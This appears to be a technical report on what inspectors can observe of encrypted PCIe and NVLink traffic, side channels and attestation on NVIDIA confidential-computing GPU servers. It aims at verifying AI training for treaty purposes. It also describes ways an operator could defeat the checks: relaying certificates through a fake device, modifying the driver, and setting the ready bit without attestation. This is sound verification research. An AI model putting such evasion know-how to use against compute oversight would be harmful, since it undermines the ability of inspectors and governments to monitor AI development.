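The sequence numbers in the last row could help an inspector. The receiver uses them to notice lost packets, and a tap could use them to check its own record for gaps. If the sender repeats a damaged packet, the number also shows that the second copy is not new data. According to Makaram and Harriman, IDE also does not cover the link's short control packets, which acknowledge data and regulate its flow. None of this information has cryptographic protection, so it is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the link.

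Packet-level encryption replaces the driver's 16-byte tag on the whole batch with a 12-byte authentication code on each packet. Without the tag, the batch fits in exactly 512 payloads instead of 513, but the codes add 6,144 bytes in total. Devices can reduce this overhead through aggregation, in which several packets share one code. Manocha notes that packets from other streams may appear between packets that share a code. The batch remains just as easy to measure, because each packet still has its own header and length.

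### Link streams, selective streams and switches

An IDE stream is an encrypted connection between two PCIe ports, with its own keys. A link stream joins two directly connected ports and encrypts all the data packets between them. A selective stream can join ports that have switches between them, such as the GPU's port and the processor's, and encrypts only packets that match certain address ranges or device IDs. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says the maximum is 8 link streams and 256 selective streams.

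A switch routes memory requests by address and completions by requester ID, and it needs the packet type to know which rule applies. In a link stream, the switch can decrypt each packet as it arrives and encrypt it again for the next hop. It holds the plaintext in between, which is presumably why Makaram and Harriman list the switch among the components that must be trustworthy. In a selective stream, the switch has no key and passes the packet on unchanged. Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* says that an attacker in control of the switch could then, at most, copy the encrypted data.

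Headers stay readable so that packets can be routed through a switch that nobody has to trust. The part of CXL that handles shared memory does require trusted switches. It allows only link streams, which every switch must be able to decrypt, and it can encrypt all but 32 bits of the header. In a patent filing, *Stream Routing and IDE Enhancements for PCIe*, Harriman proposes that PCIe switches route by the stream number in the IDE prefix, which would allow devices to encrypt more of the header. If PCIe adopted this, an inspector could not assume that a new generation of hardware exposed the same fields as the last.

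The choice of stream also affects what equipment an inspector could insert. According to Synopsys, a device cannot set up a link stream with what should be its direct neighbor if someone has put a switch in between. A monitoring device that worked as a switch would therefore need selective streams, and the operator would have to install it before the connection was set up. A passive tap, which only copies the signal, should not cause this failure because it is not a port.

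### Partial header encryption

PCIe 6.0 lets devices encrypt part of the header. Chhabriya (2024), in *Partial Header Encryption in Integrity and Data Encryption for PCIe*, says the feature is meant to prevent side-channel attacks that analyze headers. PCI-SIG evidently took traffic analysis more seriously than NVIDIA did in its threat model, but the fields it chose to hide mostly describe where the data is rather than how much there is.

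Besides "off", the feature has four modes, which encrypt different amounts of the address. The first hides bits 2 to 17, so an observer still knows the location to within 256 KiB. The batch of 131,072 bytes is half that size, so all its requests would have the same visible address, or two neighboring ones if it crossed a boundary. The other modes reveal the location only to within 64 MiB, 16 GiB and 4 TiB, the last of which would cover the whole memory of most servers.

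All four modes also hide the byte enables, which mark which bytes in the first and last four-byte units belong to the request. An observer who reads a length of 10 units therefore knows only that the request covers between 34 and 40 bytes. This might matter for a tiny control message, but not for a large copy. Chhabriya describes no mode that encrypts the length, and says information needed for routing and basic processing stays readable.

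It is unclear whether shipping hardware uses the feature. Synopsys lists it in a PCIe 7.0 design block that it licenses to chipmakers, which shows only that a chip could include it. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not mention it in their description of IDE on Blackwell. An inspector could check a particular server by reading the stream's control register, where the mode is set. A tap might also show it, because the addresses requested during a large copy normally rise in regular steps, whereas encrypted address bits would look random.

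### How a CVM accepts a GPU

IDE protects the path between two ports. A separate protocol, TDISP, governs whether a GPU may use a CVM's private memory. TDISP relies on two security managers, one in the processor's trusted hardware or firmware and one in the GPU. The hypervisor carries messages between them but cannot read the protected ones.

The two managers first open an authenticated session, in which the processor's manager checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements. It then uses the session to set the IDE keys at both ends. Meanwhile, the hypervisor configures a device interface for the CVM, either a whole GPU or part of one, and requests that the interface be locked. The CVM then examines the evidence about the GPU. If it accepts the device, the interface starts running and can exchange trusted traffic with the CVM.

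Manocha describes four states for the interface: unlocked, locked, running and error. In the locked and running states, a reset or any attempt to change protected configuration registers sends the interface into the error state. An inspector's software on the host therefore could not change these registers during a training run without interrupting it.

The T bit in the IDE prefix marks a packet as trusted. The GPU accepts a packet addressed to its protected memory only if the interface is running and the bit is set. The GPU also sets the bit on its own requests to the CVM's memory, and the processor checks whether the device may access the address. Gu and colleagues outline how Intel and AMD do this. In Intel's TDX Connect, a trusted software module controls the translation of the GPU's addresses into private memory. In AMD's SEV-TIO, the processor's memory-management unit for devices keeps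 a table of each device's security attributes.

Since the prefix is readable, a tap should be able to tell marked packets from unmarked ones, and could measure how much of a GPU's traffic belonged to a trusted connection. The same link could still carry unencrypted packets, because a selective stream covers only the traffic assigned to it and TDISP does not require ordinary configuration requests to be encrypted.

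TDISP also has the processor's security manager set the link keys, so software in the CVM, which holds the session keys today, should have no access to them. This helps an inspector only a little, because the operator can still pad or delay the data before encryption. But because the hardware divides the data into packets, an operator who modified NVIDIA's open-source driver would have less control over individual packets than over whole copies.

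### The view from the host and from the link

NVIDIA has published no traffic measurements for this method, so the comparison below follows from the design.

| Observation point | With the bounce buffer | With IDE and TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Ciphertext in shared memory; some driver message headers | Device and stream setup; no staged copy of the data |
| PCIe switch | Headers; ciphertext | Headers and ciphertext in a selective stream; plaintext in a link stream |
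| Tap on the GPU's link | Headers with buffer addresses; ciphertext | Headers with the data's own addresses, unless encrypted; trusted-traffic mark; ciphertext |

Host software loses almost everything it could observe before. Ciphertext now exists only on the link between the processor's port and the GPU, so host software has no buffer refills to count. The readable headers of the driver's messages to the GSP might also disappear, since a GPU with access to private memory would not need the message queues in shared memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether NVIDIA would move the queues.

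The host could still detect the connection. *PCI/IDE*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel, has the operating system reserve a selective stream at the GPU's port and at the processor's. System software also sets the registers of the processor's port on AMD servers, while TDX Connect sets them on Intel servers. The host can therefore tell which devices have encrypted streams and when it set them up, but this doesn't reveal the volume of data.

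A tap still records the length, direction and time of each packet. With direct access, it also records addresses that point to the program's own buffers. These are more useful than the addresses seen with the bounce buffer, which reveal little about the data because large copies keep reusing the same small area of shared memory. The direct-access addresses might not be physical ones, since the processor translates them, but each one should stay the same for as long as the program and its operating system keep its buffer in place.

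For example, suppose the GPU restores 1.1 GiB of a language model's key-value cache from system memory, as in Yin and Wang's test, and later reads the same addresses again. An observer at the tap could infer that the server had probably restored the same stored text. The ciphertext would not reveal this, because it would be different each time. The inference could be wrong, because the server might have put new data at the same addresses. Partial header encryption would make the visible addresses less precise, but its weakest mode would still leave thousands of distinguishable 256-KiB blocks.

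The timing on the link would probably change too. With no staging buffer, the GPU could read a large copy without pausing between half-megabyte chunks, and anyone tapping the link would have to find the boundaries between copies from jumps in the address. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect better performance because the driver would no longer copy data into and out of shared memory, but they give no figures.

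With encryption in the link hardware, 50 gigabytes per second might be normal in confidential mode, which would make the rough speed check less reliable. The inspector could instead look for the IDE prefix on the packets, which would be a more direct test.

### Traffic between a GPU and a network card

With GPUDirect RDMA, the network card in an ordinary AI server sends a read request to a GPU address. If both devices are on the same PCIe switch, the switch can pass the request and the data between them without going through the processor's memory. GPUs in different servers exchange gradients at high speed this way.

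Confidential mode did not support this as of 2025, so the data has to go through the CVM:

1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it over PCIe to a bounce buffer.
2. The driver decrypts it into the CVM's private memory.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts it again for the network and puts it in another shared buffer.
4. The network card reads it over PCIe and sends it out.

The data therefore crosses PCIe twice, on two links with different encryption. If a GPU sends 16 gigabytes of gradients to another server, a tap on the GPU's link records about 16 gigabytes going to the processor, and a tap on the network card's link records a similar amount leaving a little later. Host software can measure both transfers. Padding or compression in the CVM could make the two amounts differ, as could mixing in traffic from other GPUs.

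TDISP allows two shorter routes. In one, the GPU and the network card set up an encrypted stream with each other, and the PCIe switch forwards packets it cannot decrypt. In the other, each device has an encrypted stream to the processor, which decrypts packets from one device and re-encrypts them for the other. The CVM must accept both devices in either case, because the network card decrypts the packets and holds the plaintext. The card would then have to encrypt the data again before sending it to another building or an untrusted network switch.

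The first route would be harder for an inspector to monitor. The traffic might never reach the processor, in which case a tap between the switch and the processor would miss it. Only a tap on the GPU's or the network card's own link, or a record made in the switch, would be sure to capture it.

The standard permits both routes, but an NVIDIA server may not support either. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe direct access only between the processor and the GPU, and say that any switch between them should pass IDE packets through. They do not discuss network cards in this context. A direct route would require at least driver support on both sides and a network card that supports TDISP.

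### Availability and known flaws

The standards are older than the working systems. According to *tee io validator*, a tool for testing devices, IDE became part of the main standard in PCIe 6.0 and TDISP in PCIe 6.1. Both also exist as additions to PCIe 5.0, so a device can support them without using the newest link generation. In March 2023, Intel published the architecture of TDX Connect, the processor's side of TDISP 1.0 (Intel, 2023). Intel's specification page lists trusted device access under TDX 2.0.

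Direct access also needs a compatible GPU, firmware, driver and operating system. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper left the status of direct access on Blackwell unclear, but it was probably a future feature, because driver 590 still used only staging buffers. Gu and colleagues report that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in kernel 6.19, released in February 2026, with further parts planned for later releases. A standard kernel of that date therefore probably lacked full support for the method.

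This makes the bounce buffer the safer assumption for a server running software from that period, but the arrangement may not last. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell needs supported firmware and driver releases to use the link encryption, so an update could move an existing server to direct access if its processor is compatible. An inspection method that relies on the host's view of shared memory might then stop working without any visible change to the machine, though a tap on the GPU's link would still measure the traffic.

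IDE itself has known weaknesses. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws in the standard:

- A missing check could let an attacker reorder packets, so that the receiver processes old data.
- After a request has timed out, the receiver could accept wrong data from an injected packet with a matching tag.
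- A device that did not fully clear a stream or change its keys could accept stale packets.

An attacker would need physical or low-level access to the link. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the first flaw 1.8, or low, on the standard severity scale. Intel and AMD listed their products as affected, and SC Media identifies certain Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors, which suggests that server chips with IDE were already shipping by then. NVIDIA listed its products as not affected but published no explanation.

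The low rating may understate the problem for an inspection, since the operator has unlimited physical access to the link. But the flaws mainly affect whether the receiver gets the right data. They do not reveal the key to an eavesdropper, and a tap could still measure the packets. It would be harder to know what the receiver did with them. If it processed an old packet in place of a new one, the recorded sizes could be correct while the assumed order of the data was wrong. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has drafted a change to the standard to address reordering, and the CERT Coordination Center advises users to install firmware updates from their suppliers.

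## NVLink traffic between GPUs

PCIe is an open standard, so anyone can look up which parts of an encrypted packet stay readable, but NVLink is proprietary to NVIDIA. The most detailed public descriptions of NVLink packets cover its first two generations, from 2016 and 2017, long before Blackwell's encryption. Most claims about what an observer could read on an encrypted NVLink are therefore inferences from those old formats, how the switches work, and speed tests from 2026.

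### Reads and writes between GPUs

NVLink lets a GPU access another GPU's memory. A GPU kernel can read or write a few values there directly, or change a value with an atomic operation, which no other GPU can interrupt halfway. For larger transfers, the copy engines move whole buffers. Communication libraries such as NVIDIA's NCCL use these reads and writes to build collective operations, including all-reduce, which gives every GPU the sum of all the GPUs' gradients.

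*NVSwitch and DGX-2* (Ishii, Foley and colleagues, 2018), NVIDIA's presentation of its first NVLink switch, explains that NVLink packets carry physical addresses because each GPU translates a program's addresses before sending anything. A tap on an unencrypted link could therefore record where in the other GPU's memory each piece of data belonged. Training repeats the same steps many times, usually with the same buffers, so the addresses alone would probably let an observer separate gradients from activations.

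### The packet format of 2016

In first-generation NVLink, a packet consists of a header, up to 16 units of payload and two optional units with extra address information, according to NVIDIA's conference presentation *Pascal GPU with NVLink* (Danskin and Foley, 2016). Each unit, or flit, is 16 bytes. WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, gives the widths of the header fields.

| Part of the packet | Size | Contents |
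|---|---|---|
| Header, error check | 25 bits | Checksum of this header and the previous packet's payload |
| Header, transaction field | 83 bits | Request type, address, flow control, tag |
| Header, link field | 20 bits | Packet length, acknowledgement number |
| Address extension | One flit, if needed | Address bits that rarely change |
| Byte enables | One flit, if needed | Which bytes a request covers |
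| Payload | 0 to 16 flits | Up to 256 bytes of data |

The packet length would be the most useful field to an observer. The receiver also needs it early, to know where the next header begins. Danskin and Foley explain that the checksum covers the current header and the *previous* payload so that the receiver can use the length as soon as possible. *System and method for early packet header verification*, an NVIDIA patent (Glaser, Tyson and colleagues, 2019), describes the same arrangement, with a header field for the number of flits still to come. It also describes single-flit packets for error recovery and power management, which an observer would have to separate from data. NVIDIA filed the original application in 2015, so neither document shows what happened to the length field once NVIDIA added encryption.

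NVIDIA did not document the second-generation format, but Zhang, Marquez and colleagues worked out part of it by experiment in *NVBleed* (2025). They copied buffers of different sizes between two V100 GPUs and read a counter of the data received. The counter rose in steps of 32 bytes, and a second link came into use once a copy exceeded 256 bytes. They concluded that the maximum payload was still 256 bytes and the smallest transfer was 32 bytes. An observer who added up packet lengths on such a link could find the size of a copy to within 32 bytes.

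Sending the 16 gigabytes of gradients in the earlier example would take 62.5 million packets of 256 bytes each. Packet size might also reveal which part of the GPU sent the data. In their bandwidth figures for the V100, Ishii and colleagues assume 128-byte packets for reads and writes by GPU kernels, and 256-byte packets for the copy engines.

Later generations of NVLink differ enough that this format is not a reliable guide to Hopper or Blackwell servers. According to NVIDIA's introduction to its third-generation switch, built for Hopper, the link uses a new signaling method and additional forms of error correction. When NVLink joins several servers, each server also has its own address space, so packets that leave a server must carry a different kind of address.

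### How an NVSwitch forwards a packet

An NVSwitch connects many NVLinks through a crossbar, a grid of internal paths that can join any input to any output. In the 2018 design, each port checks an incoming packet for errors, works out where it should go and passes it to the crossbar. The port also checks whether the packet is allowed to go there and tracks open transactions, presumably to match replies to requests.

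The switch also rewrites packets. NVLink is designed for a GPU communicating with one other GPU, so the switch has to make traffic from several GPUs look as if it came from one. ServeTheHome's report on the talk described this as spoofing. Rewriting complicates encryption, because if the sender's authentication tag covered the whole header, any change the switch made to the header would make the packet fail the receiver's check. NVIDIA would have to leave the changeable fields out of the tag, give the switch a key or stop rewriting packets.

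A single transfer normally passes through several switches at once. In a Hopper server, each GPU has 18 NVLinks, spread over all four switches, and the sender distributes its data among the links. If the split were even, each link would carry about 0.9 GB of the 16 GB. An observer with access to one link could multiply its traffic by 18 to estimate the total, but this would assume an even split. Zhang and colleagues found that the links on their V100s did not share the data in a consistent pattern.

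### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so the switches have to be inside the trusted boundary with the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's R580 release notes, the mode runs only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers, and NCCL is the only communication library it supports. If the operator stayed within the supported configuration, an inspector could therefore expect the GPUs to exchange data in NCCL's patterns.

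Asad and Grunseid ran training and inference with Blackwell's NVLink encryption on driver 595, which is good evidence that it works in practice. NVIDIA documents the encrypted mode for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, although Converge Digest reported that Blackwell's NVLink switch can connect 72 GPUs in one rack.

NVIDIA advertises that its next generation, Rubin, will remove that limit. Its confidential-computing page presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the "interconnects" between them, but doesn't specify whether that term covers the switch chips or only the links. The page gives no driver or firmware version and no test results, and it refers readers to a separate list for supported configurations. It is evidence of what NVIDIA intends to sell, but an inspector couldn't use it to work out how a particular rack behaves.

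### What might be readable on an encrypted link

NVIDIA's release notes, product page and performance blog do not describe how encryption changes an NVLink packet. They leave open which header fields remain readable, whether the GPU pads packets to hide their length, and whether an idle link looks different from a busy one.

Some of the answer follows from the need to route. A switch cannot forward a packet without knowing where it should go, so the switch must be able to read some destination information. But this does not mean that a tap can read it too. NVIDIA could have chosen either of two designs, which resemble the selective and link streams of PCIe:

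- **End-to-end encryption.** The switch has no key, so the header fields it needs must cross the link in readable form. Judging by the 2018 design, these would include at least part of the address and probably the packet length and type. The GPUs could still hide the lower part of the address, as PCIe's partial header encryption does.
- **Link-by-link encryption.** The switch has keys for each link, so the sender could encrypt the entire header, and a tap might see nothing but a stream of random-looking bits.

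The published hints suggest that Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic end to end, so that the switches never hold plaintext, but NVIDIA has not published enough to settle whether the switch is inside the trusted boundary. NVIDIA's introduction to the third-generation switch lists "GPU-internal Encryption" as NVLink's counterpart to the security features of a network card, though it wrote this about Hopper. On Blackwell, Targon's instructions put the software that configures the switches on the untrusted host, which would be an odd choice if the switches held plaintext. That doesn't rule out plaintext in the switches, because a chip can protect its keys from the software that configures it, and the third-generation switch already has a security processor.

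An inspector's tap could probably measure how much data each pair of GPUs exchanged, and when, if the traffic is encrypted end to end. If it is encrypted link by link, the tap might not be able to distinguish data from filler, and the inspector would then depend on the switch's own counters.

Encryption alone doesn't hide whether a link is in use. According to WikiChip, second-generation NVLink could deactivate idle lanes to save power. Anyone measuring the signal could probably detect that without reading any packets. If Blackwell's links do the same, an observer could at least distinguish long idle periods from activity. To hide the idle periods, the GPUs would have to send dummy traffic all the time, which would use power.

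### Addition inside the switch

Since Hopper, NVIDIA's switches have been able to do part of an all-reduce themselves, a feature called SHARP. In the ordinary method, each of eight GPUs is responsible for adding up one eighth of the gradients. It sends the other seven eighths to the GPUs responsible for them, and later sends its finished eighth to all seven. With 16 gigabytes of gradients, that comes to 14 gigabytes twice, or 28 gigabytes sent per GPU. With SHARP, the switch collects the gradients, adds them up and distributes the result. Each GPU sends its own 16 gigabytes and one finished eighth, about 18 gigabytes in total. (These totals are derived from NVIDIA's description, which puts the saving at roughly half.)

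The switch cannot do this with end-to-end encryption. Adding two ciphertexts doesn't produce a ciphertext of the sum, and the receiving GPU would reject the result because its authentication tag would be wrong. Even multicast, in which the switch copies one packet to several GPUs, would require all of them to share a key and agree on the IV. With link-by-link encryption, the switch could do both, but it would have to be trustworthy.

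Confidential mode seems to rule out both. Asad and Grunseid report that multicast through the switch is blocked on Blackwell, so software that depends on it has to use a slower or different route. The R580 notes list six multicast functions that do not work in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode either. Programs use those functions to set up the groups of GPUs on which SHARP operates, so SHARP is probably unavailable in both modes, though neither source confirms this. Encryption cannot be the only reason for blocking multicast, because Hopper's NVLink traffic is plaintext.

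The same training job could send 18 gigabytes per GPU per step in ordinary mode and 28 in confidential mode, without any change to the model. An inspector comparing an operator's NVLink traffic with a reference run would need to account for this difference.

### The measured cost of NVLink encryption

Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted NVLink on four B200 GPUs and repeated each test in ordinary mode on the same machine.

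| Test | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by GPU kernels | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Writes by GPU kernels | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Small write, median time | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

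The first four rows are presumably sums of separate tests on different pairs of GPUs, because four GPUs with 1.8 terabytes per second each could not move that much data at once. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss of speed for both all-reduce and all-to-all (in which every GPU sends different data to every other), but the speeds they report imply losses of 16% and 13%.

Given these losses, NVIDIA probably does not pad short packets to full length, and their lengths still depend on the data. Suppose Blackwell still used the V100's packet sizes, and encryption added two flits to every packet. A kernel's 128-byte packet would grow from 9 flits to 11, an 18.2% loss of bandwidth, and a copy engine's 256-byte packet would grow from 17 to 19, a 10.5% loss. Both figures are close to the measurements. If the GPU instead padded every packet to 256 bytes, kernels would lose nearly half their bandwidth.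 This evidence is weak because Blackwell's real packet sizes are unknown. In ordinary mode, kernels also read slightly faster than the copy engines, which the V100's packet sizes would not predict.

Confidential mode slowed training more than most inference. A training step of a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds in ordinary mode, a 13% slowdown. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, slowed by 11%. The 41-billion-parameter model slowed by 24% when it used 8-bit numbers for part of its arithmetic.

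Asad and Grunseid attribute all of this to encrypted collective operations, but the last figure is too large for that explanation. At their measured speeds, an all-reduce takes 19% longer with encryption, so even a step consisting entirely of all-reduces would slow by only 19%. Slower kernel launches or the delay on small messages might account for the rest. Their comparison also switches on both the processor's memory protection and the GPU's confidential mode, so it can't isolate the slowdown from NVLink.

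For inference, the slowdown from confidential mode depended on how the operator divided the model and on the length of the text. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs, which then need an all-reduce in every layer. Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model with tensor parallelism, using 32 concurrent requests and 1,024-token prompts. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% with 256-token answers and by 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. They explain that reading the prompt requires large all-reduces, while generating each token requires only small ones, whose delay overlaps with memory access.

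Longer prompts had opposite effects on the loss in two models. With part of the 229-billion-parameter model split across pairs of GPUs, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a 397-billion-parameter model without that split, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The two runs also differed in the model and the number of GPUs, so they don't prove that the split caused the difference, but the results are consistent with that explanation.

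In its own test of the 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs, NVIDIA attributes the slowdown to slower kernel launches and slower PCIe transfers and does not mention NVLink. It does not report how much each contributes, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts Asad and Grunseid's explanation.

If the slowdown depends on how a model is split and how long its prompts are, measuring it might reveal something about both. Asad and Grunseid did not test this because they excluded security from their study, and there seems to be no published test elsewhere. An observer who saw only a confidential run would know how long each step took, but not how long it would have taken without encryption. An inspector could ask the operator to run the same job in both modes, but small differences would still be unreliable. With 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, single runs of the 229-billion-parameter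 model showed losses of 4.8% and 1.1% for the same settings, while the medians of five runs were 2.8% and 3.6%.

### Side-channel experiments on NVLink

Zhang and colleagues showed that one program can learn about another from the NVLink they share, though on older hardware and without confidential mode. They used two machines, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud server with eight V100s. Neither had an NVSwitch, so the GPUs were wired directly to each other.

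The main method relies on contention. A spy program repeatedly copies 256 bytes from one GPU to another and times each copy with the processor's clock. When another program uses the same link, the copy takes longer. A transfer of only 4 bytes could slow the copy by more than 10%, and transfers above 256 bytes did so consistently. The spy program needs no special permissions. Some tests also used the GPU's NVLink counters, which on older drivers included other users' traffic.

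To measure how much information this could carry, they had one program signal to another by using the link for a 1 and leaving it idle for a 0. On the V100s, the receiver got 70.59 kilobits per second, with 4.78% of bits wrong. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported 45.5 kilobits per second with the same kind of channel, and had also shown that congestion can be used to identify applications.

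The 2025 experiments on identifying applications are closer to an inspector's problem. The team recorded 50 traces from each of 18 known programs, eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. They trained a classifier on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The table gives the best F1 score for each setup. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 100% is perfect.

| GPUs in use | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
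|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

Guessing among 18 programs would be right about 6% of the time, so these results are strong. But the classifier only had to choose among programs it had already seen. An inspector would have to recognize jobs that the operator had not supplied in advance and might have disguised. The neural networks were also small image models and similar networks that predate large language models, training on a standard set of handwritten digits.

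In another experiment, the spy identified which of 50 cartoon characters a program was rendering, with a score of 86.9% using timing and 91.6% using the counters. The counters also worked between virtual machines that had separate GPUs but were still joined by an unused NVLink, with a score above 88%. Timing did not work there because the spy could not send traffic over the victim's link.

Encryption alone would not stop the contention method, which measures delay rather than content. Confidential mode does make the method harder to set up, because in the eight-GPU modes all the GPUs belong to one CVM and no other tenant's program could share the links. The inspector's program would have to run inside the operator's CVM, where the operator could interfere with it. Restricting the GPU's timers would not prevent the attack, since the spy program uses the processor's clock. However, small writes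 take longer in confidential mode, and their timing may be less regular, which could make small delays harder to detect.

The NVSwitch would probably weaken the method further. Ishii and colleagues describe its traffic as "non-interfering" unless two transfers have the same destination. A spy on one GPU would therefore not notice traffic between two others unless it was also sending data to one of them. To monitor a particular GPU, it would have to keep sending data there, which would slow the operator's job slightly and reveal the monitoring. Zhang and colleagues left switched systems for future work.

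## Device identities, counters and management telemetry

A tap can record that a packet went to a certain address, but an inspector would also want to know which physical GPU was at that address. The operator's system assigns the addresses on PCIe and NVLink and can change them. Each GPU has a certificate based on a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip, and the operator can't change that key. But ordinary packets don't contain the certificate, so the inspector would have to find out which certificate belongs to the GPU on each link.

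### Addresses and serial numbers

The requester ID in a PCIe packet header consists of three numbers, for the bus, the device and the function (a subdivision of the device). The server's firmware or operating system assigns the bus numbers at startup, when it detects what is plugged in. If the operator swaps one GPU for another in the same slot, the new GPU will normally get the same requester ID.

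Software inside the CVM may see a different address for the GPU from the one on the wire, because the hypervisor can place the GPU on a virtual PCIe bus. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Pass-through GPU-CC with pcie-root-port* did this with two lines of hypervisor settings, one creating a virtual port and the other attaching the GPU to it. An inspector comparing a list of GPUs from the CVM with a tap's record would need the host's mapping between the two sets of addresses.

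NVLink has its own identifiers. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists everything that the company's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), can report, including the NVLink cluster to which a GPU belongs and, for each switch port, the PCIe address of the device at the other end. It also includes the chassis serial number, the rack slot and the tray. An inspector would want all of these, but the list does not mention signatures, and DCGM gets the values from software that the operator runs.

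| Identifier | Who sets it | Protected by a signature |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe bus, device and function numbers | Host; the hypervisor sets the CVM's version | No |
| NVLink cluster and group | Presumably the software that configures the switches | None documented |
| Chassis serial number, slot and tray | Presumably the server's maker or management system | None documented |
| GPU serial number and unique ID, as DCGM reports them | Presumably NVIDIA, at manufacture | None documented |
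| Device identity certificate | NVIDIA, at manufacture | Yes |

### Attestation step by step

In attestation, a program called a verifier checks whether a GPU is genuine and in an approved state. Gu and colleagues traced most of the process by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's verification software and kernel driver:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the authority that provisioned the GPU, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority.
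2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks the chain of signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the boot firmware.
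5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks the signature on them and compares them with the measurements. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The nonce is part of SPDM, the industry protocol that NVIDIA uses to authenticate the GPU and set up the session keys. Because the signature covers the nonce, the operator cannot reuse a good report after changing the GPU's settings.

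The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A firmware update would therefore probably change this key, but the device identity key should stay the same for the life of the chip. An inspector keeping a register of GPUs should list them by device identity certificate.

The inspector would also have to choose the nonce and run the verifier, or at least receive the certificates and the signed report in full. A message from the operator's CVM that attestation succeeded would prove nothing. A working GPU has not necessarily passed attestation either. According to NVIDIA's R580 release notes, the driver in full confidential mode blocks work until someone sets a "ready" bit, but users can set that bit by hand without attesting the GPU.

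NVIDIA would have a large part in this, since it issues the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the reference values. Governments on both sides of a treaty would have to accept that role. A data center without an internet connection would also need a way to bring in current copies of the revocation list and the reference values.

### What an attestation report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine NVIDIA GPU signed it and was running firmware that NVIDIA recognizes. It should also distinguish full confidential mode from development mode, since attestation identifies a GPU in development mode and fails it, according to the R580 notes. In Protected PCIe mode, attestation measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement.

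Software can also read the mode from the driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the documentation for its management library NVML, lists one value for whether confidential computing is on and another for development mode. A third value gives the multi-GPU mode as none, Protected PCIe or "NVLE", presumably short for NVLink encryption. These are ordinary software readings, so an inspector should rely on the signed report instead.

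The report describes the GPU at one moment, but Gu and colleagues found that a change to the confidential mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, which also deletes the session keys. The driver would then have to negotiate new keys to continue exchanging encrypted data. An inspector with a tap that could detect the start of this negotiation would know when to ask for a new report. This is an inference from the startup sequence, and no one seems to have tried it.

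As Gu and colleagues describe it, the attestation report contains nothing that would reveal which program ran or how much data moved. Its measurements are hashes of items whose correct values NVIDIA can publish in advance. A workload has no such value, and neither does a byte counter, whose correct reading changes constantly. NVIDIA could presumably add a signed counter as a separate field, but the verifier would need another way to judge the number.

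The report doesn't give the GPU's location either. A GPU moved to another building could answer an inspector's request over a network with the same certificate and measurements. In their threat model, Gu and colleagues assume that an adversary can detach GPUs, reattach them or give them to another CVM. The GPU would still be genuine after any of these changes.

A GPU's report also can't show what software is running in the CVM. It identifies the driver version, but the operator could have modified the driver's open-source part and kept the version number. To detect this, an inspector would need a second report from the CPU that measures the CVM. Physical attacks on CPU memory buses have undermined this kind of attestation, and in 2026 Gu and colleagues still listed flaws in AMD's and Intel's CVMs as a way to defeat the GPU's protection.

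### Matching a certificate to a link

An inspector who has a valid certificate and a tap on a PCIe link still has to show that the certificate and the link belong to the same GPU. No NVIDIA document covers this, so the methods below are suggestions based on the design.

The simplest way to identify a GPU would be to tap the link and read the GPU's certificate. When the CVM starts, the driver and the GPU do not yet share a key, so their first messages have to be unencrypted, and these probably include the certificates. The operator should have little objection to the recording of these messages, because they contain no model weights or user data.

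The operator could defeat this method by putting a fake device on the tapped link that forwards the messages to a genuine GPU somewhere else and returns its answers. The right certificate would then cross the link even though the GPU was not there. The added delay might expose the trick, but only if the inspector knew precisely how long a GPU takes to answer.

Physical isolation would be more reliable. The inspector could do the following when installing the taps:

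1. Interrupt one tapped link while leaving the others connected.
2. Send a new nonce to every GPU in the server.
3. Record which certificate fails to answer, and assign it to that link.
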